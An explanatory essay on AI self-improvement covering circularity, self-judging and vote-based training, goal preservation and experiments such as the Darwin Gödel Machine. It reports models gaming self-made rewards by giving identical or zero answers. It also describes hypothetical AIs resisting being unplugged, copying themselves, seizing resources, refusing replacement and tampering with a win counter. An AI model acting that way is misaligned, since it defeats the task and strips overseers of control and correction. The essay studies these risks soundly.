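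Sudoku should be the ideal case, since checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. On 288 small puzzles, filtering raised the same large model's accuracy from about 9% to about 26%. The smaller models in its family gained almost nothing, because they couldn't carry out the check.

Song and colleagues also had some models judge the answers of others, which is closer to Finney's situation. For a given judge, the gain shrank as the model that wrote the answers became more capable, because its mistakes were harder to spot. A weaker judge could sometimes still help, but not reliably. When models trained repeatedly on answers they had approved themselves, the gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. The models also became less likely to find a right answer at least once in many attempts, possibly because they had failed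 to recognize rare correct answers and so learned to stop giving them.

A model can also judge its answers by voting. It answers the same question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this can work because, if each answer is independently right more than half the time, the majority is almost certain to be right with enough votes. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, three votes give about 65% and 101 votes give about 98%. But if each answer has only a 40% chance and all the wrong answers agree, 101 votes are right only about 2% of the time. Answers from a single model also aren't independent, since they tend to share its misconceptions.

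In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used these votes to train a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. The model answered each problem 32 times, and training rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. The researchers gave it no correct solutions. Its accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the three training sets, that peak matched the accuracy from the same kind of training with the true answers.

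The third set contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward the model gave itself rose sharply. By the end, the model was producing what looked like random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that this is the best possible strategy under such a reward, because identical answers always agree. The same collapse happened on an easier set when training went on for longer.

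Later work has found similar failures. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that voting accuracy fell sharply in three models trained on their own votes, but stayed stable when the training also compared answers across rephrased versions of each question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. The model also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel but again answered 0, and both answers earned the full reward.

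Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. They could stop training at the right moment, using true answers for just 1% of the problems to choose when. They could train only on the easiest third of the problems. Or they could take all the votes from the original model before training began. Training on these fixed votes was stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on votes that the model updated as it learned. The original model could therefore judge the answers of the improving model, which could not corrupt the votes.

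How far these results generalize is unclear. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) says it "remains unsettled" when training without true answers works, and warns that gains can come from test problems that leaked into the training data or from rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. Most of the models were small, and Song and colleagues found that larger ones judge themselves better. But a larger model could also get the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, so size doesn't remove that incentive. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed a wider range of self-improving systems, found that loops without outside feedback usually stall within a few rounds and sometimes make the model worse. Most practical systems therefore rely on external tests.

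### What a weaker judge can certify

A judge can most safely approve changes that make a program faster without changing its outputs, because the judge can compare the outputs or prove that they match. It can also certify better performance on problems far beyond its own ability, if it can run the check itself and the successor can't alter the check. When results arrive quickly and often, as with chess games and weather forecasts, the judge can count successes without understanding the reasons for them.

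To assess research taste, the judge can give the old and new versions small budgets and compare what they have achieved after a few years. This provides evidence, but an AI that improves every month would have gone through dozens of versions by then. For safety, the judge can reject a successor that fails a test, but a pass shows only that the tested kinds of failure occur below some rate. Restricting what the successor can do helps more, because it leaves the judge fewer possible actions to worry about.

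An AI that adopts only the changes it can certify will therefore improve much faster at mathematics, programming and games than at choosing research problems or foreseeing the effects of its plans. Its successors could be rather like Finney's Browns, brilliant engineers with poor judgement about what to build.

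## Can an AI with other goals improve itself without making intelligence its goal?

An AI whose job is to cure diseases can rank its possible successors by how many cures they would find, without knowing which is the most intelligent. Intelligence is then only a subgoal, and the answer to Finney's question "better at what?" is "at curing diseases". This is the second main reply to the circularity objection, and it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's modules or a definition of general intelligence.

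### Where a subgoal gets its value

Three years after his exchange with Finney, Yudkowsky (2001) described how this works in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for an AI that benefits people. In this design, desirability passes backwards along the AI's predictions. If A is desirable and the AI predicts that B will lead to A, B becomes desirable too, but only for as long as A is.

In his numerical example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it has 8.94, so A has an advantage of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 · 14.81, or about 12.29. Rewriting a piece of code could be such an event. If one of A's consequences later loses value and A's advantage falls to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35.

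Yudkowsky treats subgoals as a shortcut. With enough computing power, an AI could do without them and predict how well each possible action would fulfil its final goal. A medical AI with that much power could compare two versions of its own code by the number of cures it expects from each, and keep improving itself without any concept of intelligence. In practice it would need shortcuts. Yudkowsky points out that Deep Blue counted pieces because it couldn't search most positions through to the end of the game, although pieces matter in chess only because they help to win. The medical AI might similarly use a test of general reasoning as a rough guide to how many cures it will find.

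The final goal also helps answer the objection that there are too many standards of intelligence to choose from. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both sides ultimately want fewer accidents, so evidence about accidents could settle the dispute. Similarly, if one upgrade makes the medical AI better at chemistry and another makes it better at statistics, it should prefer the one that helps it find more cures. Which upgrade does that is a factual question.

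Later writers argued that nearly any goal would lead to self-improvement. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) pointed out that a system has a strong reason to look for improvements to its own software or hardware, because such a change can help it for the rest of its existence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added that denying a system access to its machine code probably wouldn't stop it from improving itself. If improvement served its goal, the system could run modified code on a layer above the original or build another agent to do the work.

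In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) included cognitive enhancement among the subgoals that agents with very different final goals are likely to share. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. He is more cautious than Omohundro about how much intelligence an agent will want. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and the drawbacks of extra intelligence may outweigh the benefits. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

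### When an upgrade is worth it

The AI adopts a change if it expects to achieve more of its present goal with the change than without it. Suppose the medical AI expects to find 100 cures in the time it has. An upgrade would take a tenth of that time and then double the AI's speed, raising the expected number of cures to 0.9 · 200 = 180, so the AI upgrades.

Suppose the upgrade might ruin the AI's goal, and that it would then find no cures. If the risk is 5%, the expected number is 0.95 · 180 = 171, and upgrading is still better. If the risk is 50%, the expected number is 90, and the AI should not upgrade. The two options are equal at a risk of 4/9, or about 44%. If a ruined AI would also do harm as bad as losing 2,000 cures, even a 5% risk would be too high, because 171 − 0.05 · 2,000 is only 71.

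The later the AI upgrades, the less it gains. With a fifth of its time left, it would find 20 more cures without upgrading. If it upgraded, it would spend half of that time on the upgrade and work twice as fast for the other half, which would also give 20. After that point, upgrading loses cures even if it carries no risk. Omohundro's argument about lasting benefits is therefore much stronger for an AI with a long future than for one that is nearly finished.

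If more upgrades are available on the same terms, each taking a tenth of the original time, doubling the speed and carrying a 5% risk of ruin, the results are as follows:

| Upgrades | Time left for cures | Speed | Cures if nothing goes wrong | Chance that the goal survives | Expected cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 90% | 2 | 180 | 95% | 171 |
| 4 | 60% | 16 | 960 | 81% | 782 |
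| 8 | 20% | 256 | 5,120 | 66% | 3,397 |
| 9 | 10% | 512 | 5,120 | 63% | 3,227 |
| 10 | 0% | 1,024 | 0 | 60% | 0 |

The best plan is eight upgrades. The AI would spend 80% of its time upgrading itself and accept a one-in-three chance of finding no cures, because the average number of cures is so much higher. Real upgrades are unlikely to keep doubling its speed without taking longer each time, but the example shows that self-improvement can take up most of an AI's time while remaining only a subgoal. The subgoal also has a limit, since the ninth upgrade isn't worth making.

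If the AI wants only 50 cures, it has little reason to upgrade. Suppose it has a 98% chance of finding them without the upgrade, and is certain to find them with it unless the upgrade ruins its goal. If the risk of ruin is 5%, upgrading lowers its chance of success from 98% to 95%.

All these figures depend on the AI being able to forecast what an upgrade will do, and a final goal doesn't give it that ability. Yudkowsky notes that a mind that wants a wet sponge, but believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge on fire. An AI with a clear goal and a mistaken theory of its own design could likewise ruin itself while fully confident that it was improving itself. The AI could try out the new version for a month, but a drug takes years to test, so it would have to measure something quicker, such as the number of promising molecules found. The goal defines "better", but the AI still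 has to judge a successor that may be more capable than itself.

### A goal that refers only to itself

The reply works because "find cures" has content of its own. A bare goal, by contrast, is "improve this goal, in keeping with its spirit, and then fulfil the improved version". A rich goal adds an aim, A, to the bare one, and here A is to cure diseases.

To learn what would fulfil the bare goal, the AI has to look at the improved version, which refers it to the next improved version, and so on, and none of these versions mentions anything in the world. Requiring each version to keep to the spirit of the last doesn't help, because a goal without content has no spirit to keep to. In the rich goal, A works like the base clause in the definition of exponentiation. The AI can start curing diseases before it has decided how to improve its goal, and it can reject any revision that would lead to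 fewer cures.

A commenter in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about a template for a self-improving AI that maximizes expected utility. The commenter expects the AI to do nothing if its utility function is left blank.

One could try to defend the bare goal with set theory. The standard axioms don't allow a set to contain itself, but mathematicians can replace one of them with the Anti-Foundation Axiom, which does. Self-reference of this kind is common. An endless list of 1s, for example, is a 1 followed by that same list. So a goal that contains itself need not be contradictory.

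But a goal can be free of contradiction and still give an AI nothing to pursue. The list contains 1s only because its definition mentions a 1. A definition that mentions only the thing being defined gives us a set whose only member is itself. The Anti-Foundation Axiom guarantees that exactly one such set exists, but however far we look inside it, we find only the same set.

Set theory doesn't guarantee that the rich goal will keep its original meaning either. If each revision changes the goal less than the one before, the goal may settle, but possibly far from where it started. Suppose every revision moves the goal in the same direction along a line. If each move is half as long as the last, the total distance approaches twice the first move, like the gains in the toy model of Yudkowsky's feedback loop. If the moves are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, each is still smaller than the last, but the total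 grows without limit, so the goal never settles.

### Judging by the present goal

The decision rule uses the AI's present goal because a change can alter the goal itself. Suppose a faulty upgrade would change the medical AI's goal to counting grains of sand, and the AI would then count a billion of them. The upgrade scores zero by the present goal but would be a great success by the new one. An AI that judged changes by its future goal would have good reason to give itself the easiest goal it could find, such as one that any outcome satisfies.

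An AI that scores results by its present goal can also go wrong if it assumes that it will keep looking for cures whatever happens to its code. It would then forecast 180 cures from the faulty upgrade too, and have no reason to avoid the fault. To apply the rule properly, the AI must score the results by its present goal but predict its later behaviour from the goal it will have after the upgrade.

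Omohundro expects capable systems to preserve their goals when they modify themselves, because a system whose goals are subtly altered may behave badly "from its current perspective" for the rest of its future. He expects such systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything, and to write their goals down explicitly, since goals left implicit in a complicated algorithm might not survive a rewrite. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has this protection built in, because it can replace its utility function only if the change is worthwhile according to the old one.

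### Whether the subgoal appears by itself

Omohundro claims that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will want to improve itself, whatever its design. Critics in the LessWrong discussion reply that he assumes a special kind of design and then deduces that it behaves as designed. One critic compares the argument to "P implies P". Chess programs have a simple goal and play better than any person, but they don't try to rewrite themselves or acquire more hardware, and the critic doubts that unlimited computing power would change this.

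The best answer in the discussion is that chess programs behave this way because of their architecture. They search through future board positions and cannot represent anything else. An AI with a broader view of the world and more flexible thinking would be more likely to find unexpected ways to win, including changing itself.

That answer is plausible, but accepting it means granting much of what the critics say. To pursue self-improvement as a subgoal, a chess program would need to represent its own code as something it can change, be able to change it, and predict how each change would affect its results. Programmers could build in these abilities, or training might produce them, but the goal of winning at chess doesn't supply them. Omohundro's claim is therefore most likely to hold for systems that already plan broadly and understand how they themselves work.

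None of this weakens the reply to the circularity objection, because the reply requires only that an AI with a goal about the world *can* have a standard of improvement. A chess program that never tries to rewrite itself, for example, would still be better or worse at chess if someone else rewrote it.

Some participants in the discussion define a system's goal as whatever its behaviour tends to bring about. One critic objects that even a leaf in the wind would then have the goal of following the path that physics dictates, so the theory predicts nothing because it fits any behaviour. For a self-improving AI, this definition would also bring back the circularity, because no change could ever be a mistake. If an upgrade made the medical AI count sand, counting sand would become its goal, and the upgrade would be an improvement by that goal. Something other than the AI's later behaviour has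 to determine what the goal is, such as a written specification or its designers' intentions.

### Goals too vague to score a change

Many goals people care about are much less definite than winning at chess. Suppose an AI's goal is to advance mathematics. One upgrade would let it prove a thousand routine results a year, and another would let it prove one deep theorem every five years. The goal doesn't rank these upgrades until someone decides how much a deep theorem is worth compared with routine results.

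A vague goal can still settle easier cases, such as an upgrade that only saves time. The AI could also ask mathematicians which results they value and use their answers to make the goal more precise. But someone has to instruct it to care about their answers, and that instruction adds more content to the goal.

A goal can also be definite but fail to rank the options. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive from city to city forever, paying for fuel without ever being better off. An AI that preferred version B of itself to version A, C to B, and A to C could waste time on upgrades in the same way. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will tend to remove such inconsistencies.

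Bostrom doubts that agents in general have much reason to improve themselves. An agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but the flaw may cost it very little if it never meets one or never bets. That is a fair point about beliefs, but inconsistent preferences about which version of itself to be are more dangerous, because an AI that acts on them can exhaust its resources even if no one exploits it.

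### An AI that declines to improve itself

Some writers argue that an AI with a clear goal would often refuse to build a more capable successor. The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considers an AI that wants to make paperclips in what he calls a jungle economy, where any agent can take all the resources of a weaker one. The AI begins with no power. He makes two assumptions:

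- An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals.
- To become more powerful, it needs an AI that specializes in accumulating power.

The power specialist would use everything it could get to become more powerful. It would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources, so the paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips instead of some. The paperclip AI therefore never switches the power specialist on. It does switch on research specialists, because they lack the power to take its resources and wouldn't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason.

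This result agrees with the decision rule. It is a more extreme version of the 50% risk case, because the assumptions make the loss certain. The result then depends on whether the AI really can't pass its goal on. Gans considers giving the specialist the goal of handing resources over to the paperclip AI. He thinks the specialist still might not stop, because it could never be sure that its work was finished and might not get another chance once it was off. He also admits that his conclusion fails if a single AI can improve itself while remaining committed to its original goal, and he leaves open whether one can.

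In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib calls Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them. He argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people. Giving the successor exactly the same goal may not remove the threat. If the first AI gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same goal gets credit only for its own, and the two are rivals. Suppose the first AI could make 100 paperclips, but its successor would take over the factory and make 1,000. Building the successor would then reduce the first AI's score from 100 to zero.

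If the goal is "as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them", the same successor is a great improvement. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one might destroy itself to let the stronger one take control. So the wording of a goal can determine whether an AI accepts its replacement. This makes Finney's remark that machines with very different architectures are new individuals more important, because an AI whose goal mentions itself has to decide whether its successor counts as itself.

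Salib also considers which abilities an AI might gain first. It might become able to improve itself before it can recognize the danger, or it might learn to pass its goals on reliably, which would remove the danger. He thinks roughly human-level intelligence is enough to recognize the danger but not to remove it, and predicts that progress will pause at about that level "if AIs have their way". That is a big assumption, because a developer can improve an AI whether or not the AI's own goals favour it. In any case, an AI that refuses an upgrade on these grounds has compared two futures and chosen the better one, which the circularity objection says it can't do.

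### Making intelligence the final goal instead

An AI with intelligence as its final goal would behave differently even if its designers gave it a good measure of intelligence. Suppose they measured it by how fast the AI could find cures. In the table, this AI would make all ten upgrades. If nothing went wrong, it would finish 1,024 times as fast as it began, but with no time left to cure anyone. It would value cures only as practice or as a way to earn money for more hardware.

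An AI that values intelligence for its own sake would also want kinds of intelligence that are useless for anything else. Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek these if it values intelligence only as a means. An AI with intelligence as its final goal would gain nothing by relying on an expert instead of becoming more intelligent itself. It would also never discard intelligence it no longer needed, as the sea squirt does when it settles in one place and absorbs much of its brain.

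An AI could also have the opposite final goal. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI that wants to be as unintelligent as possible, and Bostrom remarks that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Both would have a definite standard for changing themselves, but most people would call the resulting changes damage.

### Rich goals can still be dangerous or unstable

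Giving an AI a goal about the world answers the objection, but it doesn't make the AI safe. An AI whose goal is to find as many cures as possible might create new diseases in order to cure them. If its goal were instead to minimize the number of sick people, it would have a reason to kill patients. Omohundro argues that even a chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because all of these lead to more games of chess.

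A modest goal may not stop an AI from seeking more resources or upgrades. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as it had nothing better to do. The AI that wants 50 cures could do the same, and might then have a use for the upgrade after all.

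Yudkowsky discusses a similar scenario, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computers and wipes out humanity. He observes that everyone who hears the story knows the AI has behaved badly. He thinks an AI that could fully understand how people make that judgement might avoid such behaviour without its designers having to limit what it can do. Such an AI would need a far richer goal than "solve this problem", and that goal would be harder to specify and preserve.

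A rich goal can also differ from what its designers meant. Omohundro describes a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number directly and stop playing. He thinks that defining the goal by what should happen in the world avoids this. That removes the reason to cheat, but designers then have to define a win or a cure without referring to a record of it, which is easy for chess and hard for medicine.

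Even an AI that follows the decision rule perfectly may have reason to change its final goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both describe a system that deletes part of its goal to save storage, because it doesn't expect to need that part. The medical AI might drop a clause about smallpox, which would matter if the disease came back. Bostrom also suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it. If a hospital would share its patient records only with an AI that had done so, the medical AI might find more cures by making this change. It would then keep its promise to the hospital even when breaking it would lead to more cures.

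## What measures have self-improving programs used, and how far did they get?

The self-improving programs built so far have had much narrower goals than curing diseases. Most tried to raise their score on a set of problems, such as planning routes or repairing software. Such a score is a grounded measure, so the strict form of the circularity objection doesn't apply to them. But the score measures skill at solving those problems, while further progress depends on skill at improving programs, and a change that improves one may not improve the other.

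### Perry's doctor and patient

Mike Perry built an early program of this kind for his doctorate in 1984. He hoped that it would increase its intelligence exponentially and so transform the world. Finney described the work to the Extropians list in September 1999, after reading an article by Perry in a newsletter. The program worked roughly as follows:

1. Perry wrote a seed program that improved other systems by trying out modifications and measuring whether they helped. He started with two identical copies, which Finney called the doctor and the patient.
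2. The doctor modified the patient's heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to solve problems.
3. The patient then had a fixed amount of time to work on a problem such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The quality of its solution served as its "IQ".
4. The doctor used this IQ to decide what to modify next.
5. After some time, a copy of the improved patient replaced the doctor, and the process started again.

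The first improver program did improve its target program, and the new improver could sometimes make a few more improvements. After two or three rounds, though, it could find no more.

An IQ that depends on the length of a route isn't circular. But the doctor's job was to modify a program, and Perry was counting on heuristics that helped with the test problems to help with that job too. A rule for dividing limited time between promising options might help with both. Rerouting a round trip so that its path no longer crosses itself makes the trip shorter, but that rule wouldn't help a doctor modify a program.

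Finney suggested two reasons why the program stopped: it had reached a local optimum and lacked the tools to jump to a different kind of design, and it faced the problem of added complexity described earlier. If each round makes a program 50% smarter and 25% more complicated, then after three rounds it is about 3.4 times as smart and twice as complicated. If each round makes it 10% smarter and 20% more complicated, then after three rounds it is 1.3 times as smart and 1.7 times as complicated. Finney called the ratio of the two increases the "intelligence gain", and saw no reason for it to stay constant as a program became more intelligent. A single period when the gain fell well below 1 could stop the program or make its progress extremely slow.

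The second explanation is hard to check, because Finney gave no figures for how complicated Perry's program became. In his reply to Finney, Yudkowsky called both hypotheses "far too general and complex" for what was probably a simple program. He thought it had a limited set of heuristics, which applied to a limited set of problems and could achieve a limited set of improvements. Once it had made those improvements, it might work faster, but it couldn't improve in new ways. He named three weaknesses:

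- *Scalability.* Giving Deep Blue more speed changed the quality of its play. Giving Perry's program more speed would only produce the same results sooner.
- *Circularity.* The program doing the optimizing was too similar to the program it was optimizing, and both were too simple.
- *Generality.* The heuristics didn't apply to enough kinds of problem.

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had used "circularity" to mean a standard of improvement that refers back to itself. He now used it to mean that a system making improvements has little to add if it has the same few ideas as the system being improved. He again proposed a modular solution, in which the whole AI works on one domdule (a domain-specific module) that operates very differently from the whole.

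Perry hoped to resume the project on more powerful computers, and Finney wondered whether a million times more computing power would be enough. If Yudkowsky was right about scalability, the extra power would have made little difference. Finney acknowledged that the program had a limited repertoire and could change only so much. Another list member, Joseph Sterlynne, replied to Finney that nobody understood why some systems escape local optima and others don't, and that any large project should start with that question.

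### EURISKO and the "bootstrap fallacy"

Yudkowsky thought the same explanation applied to EURISKO, a more sophisticated program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. EURISKO used heuristics to solve problems in several fields, and could also use them to improve its own heuristics. EURISKO and Lenat's earlier program AM appeared to work well at first, but then their progress stalled.

According to Hall, AM and EURISKO are the programs people mention most often when they argue that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy". He found this ironic, because the two had come closest to the kind of learning that their critics said was impossible. He accepted that the record was poor. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area their programmers had chosen, and more general programs "learned" only when someone reprogrammed them.

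The critics also had a theoretical argument that any program that learns fast enough to be useful must eventually run out of things it can learn. Every learner needs some bias, a tendency to consider certain answers before others. A strong bias makes learning faster but restricts what the program can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck, while a weak bias leaves too many possibilities to search.

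Hall had two main replies. The first is that evolution also searches for improvements and builds on what it finds, and each new structure enlarges the space of further possibilities. By the critics' reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. The second is that a single scientist can get stuck in one way of thinking, but others in the scientific community start from different assumptions, and over time the community finds ones that work. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but that it would take a community of AIs, each about as capable as a research scientist.

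These examples refute the claim that every learning process must stall, but they don't show how to write a program that keeps going. Evolution and science both pursue many lines at once and can return to one that looked unpromising. Perry's program could do neither, because it had only one doctor and one patient, and each new doctor erased the last.

### A program that improves programs

Language models gave self-improving programs far more ideas to draw on than Perry's or Lenat's heuristics had. The Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023, whose coin-toss definition of merit appeared earlier, is one such program. Its first version, written by people, sends a language model a program and the rule for scoring it, asks for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then gave this "improver" its own code to improve.

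Zelikman and colleagues scored an improver by having it improve a simple program for another task and measuring how well the result performed. The main task was a puzzle with ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s. Each string has a label showing whether a hidden selection of positions contains an odd or even number of 1s, but a few labels are wrong. The program has to work out the pattern and label new strings correctly. The language model wasn't given this puzzle when the improver worked on its own code, so it couldn't tailor the improver directly to the puzzle.

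With GPT-4 as the language model, average results on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The first improver scored about 61%, while a simpler method, which repeatedly asked the model to improve its best solution so far, scored 64.2%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the first improver scored about 65%, slightly higher than with GPT-4, but self-improvement then lowered its average score, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%.

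One of GPT-3.5's failures shows how a good score on a task can mislead. It proposed an improver that randomly replaced text in a few lines of any program it was given. Suppose each line has a 1% chance of damage. A ten-line solution to the puzzle would then stay intact about 90% of the time, but a fifty-line improver only about 60% of the time. The change looks nearly harmless on the task but does far more harm when the improver works on itself. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a better improver on other tasks need not be better at improving itself.

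They also took a successful improver from the puzzle experiment and tried it on five tasks it hadn't been selected for:

| Task | Starting program | With the first improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing strings on a grid | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
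| The puzzle with correct labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on every task, though only barely on the second. So it had become a better improver of programs in general, at least for small algorithmic problems that could be scored quickly and automatically. Many of the strategies that GPT-4 wrote into its improvers were standard search methods, such as keeping several good solutions and developing each of them. Some of these improvers worked on a program one function at a time, much as Yudkowsky had proposed for a seed AI.

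The language model itself never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues did not call the system full recursive self-improvement. They also didn't believe its improvers were better than ones experts design by hand. Each round kept only one improver, so a bad change could make later improvers worse too. The method took a lot of computation because scoring an improver required running it on many tasks.

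### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a change only after proving that it helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test and kept a whole population of programs instead of one. Each program is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with ordinary computer code that gives it tools and a way of working. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

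1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring had the best chance, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent examined records of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent wrote this feature into a copy of its own code, which became a new agent.
4. The new agent took a series of coding tests. If it ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discarded it.

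The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from the website GitHub, or from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues state as their key assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tests should also be better at modifying itself, because modifying an agent's code is a coding task. Coding tests and self-modification are much more closely linked than planning routes and rewriting heuristics.

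On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test problems, up from 20.0% for the first. Agents in its lineage had gained the ability to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole, to try a problem several times and have a language model pick the best attempt, and to consider earlier attempts when making new ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions to find out which parts of the design mattered. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so improvements to later agents never affected how the system improved. Another always modified the highest-scoring agent, and a third kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent.

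| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the first agent made all the modifications still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30. So most of the gain didn't need recursive self-improvement, though the other 11 points are evidence that it helped. Removing the archive reduced the gain by 27 points, much more than removing self-modification did. But people wrote the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system can't change either.

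The archive is also a practical answer to Finney's worry about local optima. Twice in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, a new agent scored lower than its parent, and a later descendant then beat every agent before it. A system that kept only improvements would have rejected both lower-scoring agents. In the earlier example of the idea generator and the checker, an archive would keep the faster generator even though output fell at first, so a later change could add the faster checker.

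Another result gives more direct evidence of skill at self-modification. In the full system, about 41 of the 80 modifications produced an agent that could still edit code. When the first agent made all the modifications, only about 26 of them did. But the number was also 26 in the version without an archive, even though agents in that version modified themselves. Self-modification seems to have helped only when the system could also choose good parents.

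The headline scores probably exaggerate the gains somewhat, because the system picks the best of many agents and the best score on a small test is likely to include some luck. The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the first agent's score was almost the same, at 14.2%, but the best agent's fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, which is still more than double the first agent's. Three runs of the full system on the smaller test averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the method does not depend on one lucky run.

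Some of the improvements carried over to new conditions. The best SWE-bench agent was built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the first agent scored 20.0%. When the researchers ran it on Polyglot with either Claude model instead of the model they had used to select it, it beat the first agent by little more than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues take these last results as a sign that the improvements generalize, but such small differences hardly support that.

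A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred large language model fees. The best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had checked, but worse than the best closed agents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have matched the closed agents. The system never retrained its language model, and they think this limits how much it can improve.

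### Judging an agent by its descendants

If a better coder were always a better self-modifier, agents with high scores would have the most successful descendants. Wang and colleagues tested this in their paper on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They compared the Darwin system with the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as an agent that edits its entire codebase. After each run, they recorded the best score among each agent's descendants and compared it with the measure the system had used to choose parents. In both systems, that measure was based on the agent's own score.

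A correlation of 1 would mean the measure predicted the descendants' success perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation. For the two older systems, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. So the assumption that good coders make good self-modifiers has some support, but an agent's own score accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' success.

Part of this mismatch may come from how the researchers measured it. The first agent has a low score, but every other agent descends from it, so its best descendant is the best of them all. An excellent agent that appears near the end of a run has few descendants or none. Low correlations could therefore arise partly because older agents have had more time to produce a success, and not because high scorers are poor at modifying themselves.

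The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by their families instead. It takes an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade, adds up all the tests they have passed, and divides by the number they have taken. Suppose two agents and their descendants have these invented results:

| Agent | Its own tests passed | Its descendants' tests passed | Total for the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
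| P | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 27 of 70 (39%) |
| Q | 6 of 20 (30%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | 39 of 70 (56%) |

A system that goes by an agent's own score would choose P as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose Q. It draws a random number for each clade from a range around that clade's success rate, then picks the clade with the highest number. This won't always be the clade with the highest rate. The range is wider for clades that have taken fewer tests, because they may be better than their rates suggest. The machine narrows the ranges as the end of the run approaches.

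Like the value *V*(*x*) discussed earlier, this measure gives an agent credit for what it leads to but ultimately depends on scores from ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues try to estimate the expected score of the best agent in a clade by the end of the run. They prove that a system with the exact value could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under the simplifying assumptions that only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of a fixed budget, and every modification uses one unit of it. The budget plays a role similar to the discount *g*, since it determines how long the system can wait for a promising line to succeed.

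The real system can only estimate the measure. A new agent has no descendants, so the system has to judge it by the agent's own test results. The average can also undervalue an agent that has one brilliant descendant and many poor ones. To reduce this problem, the system gives more tests to agents that have done well so far, so their results count for more in the total.

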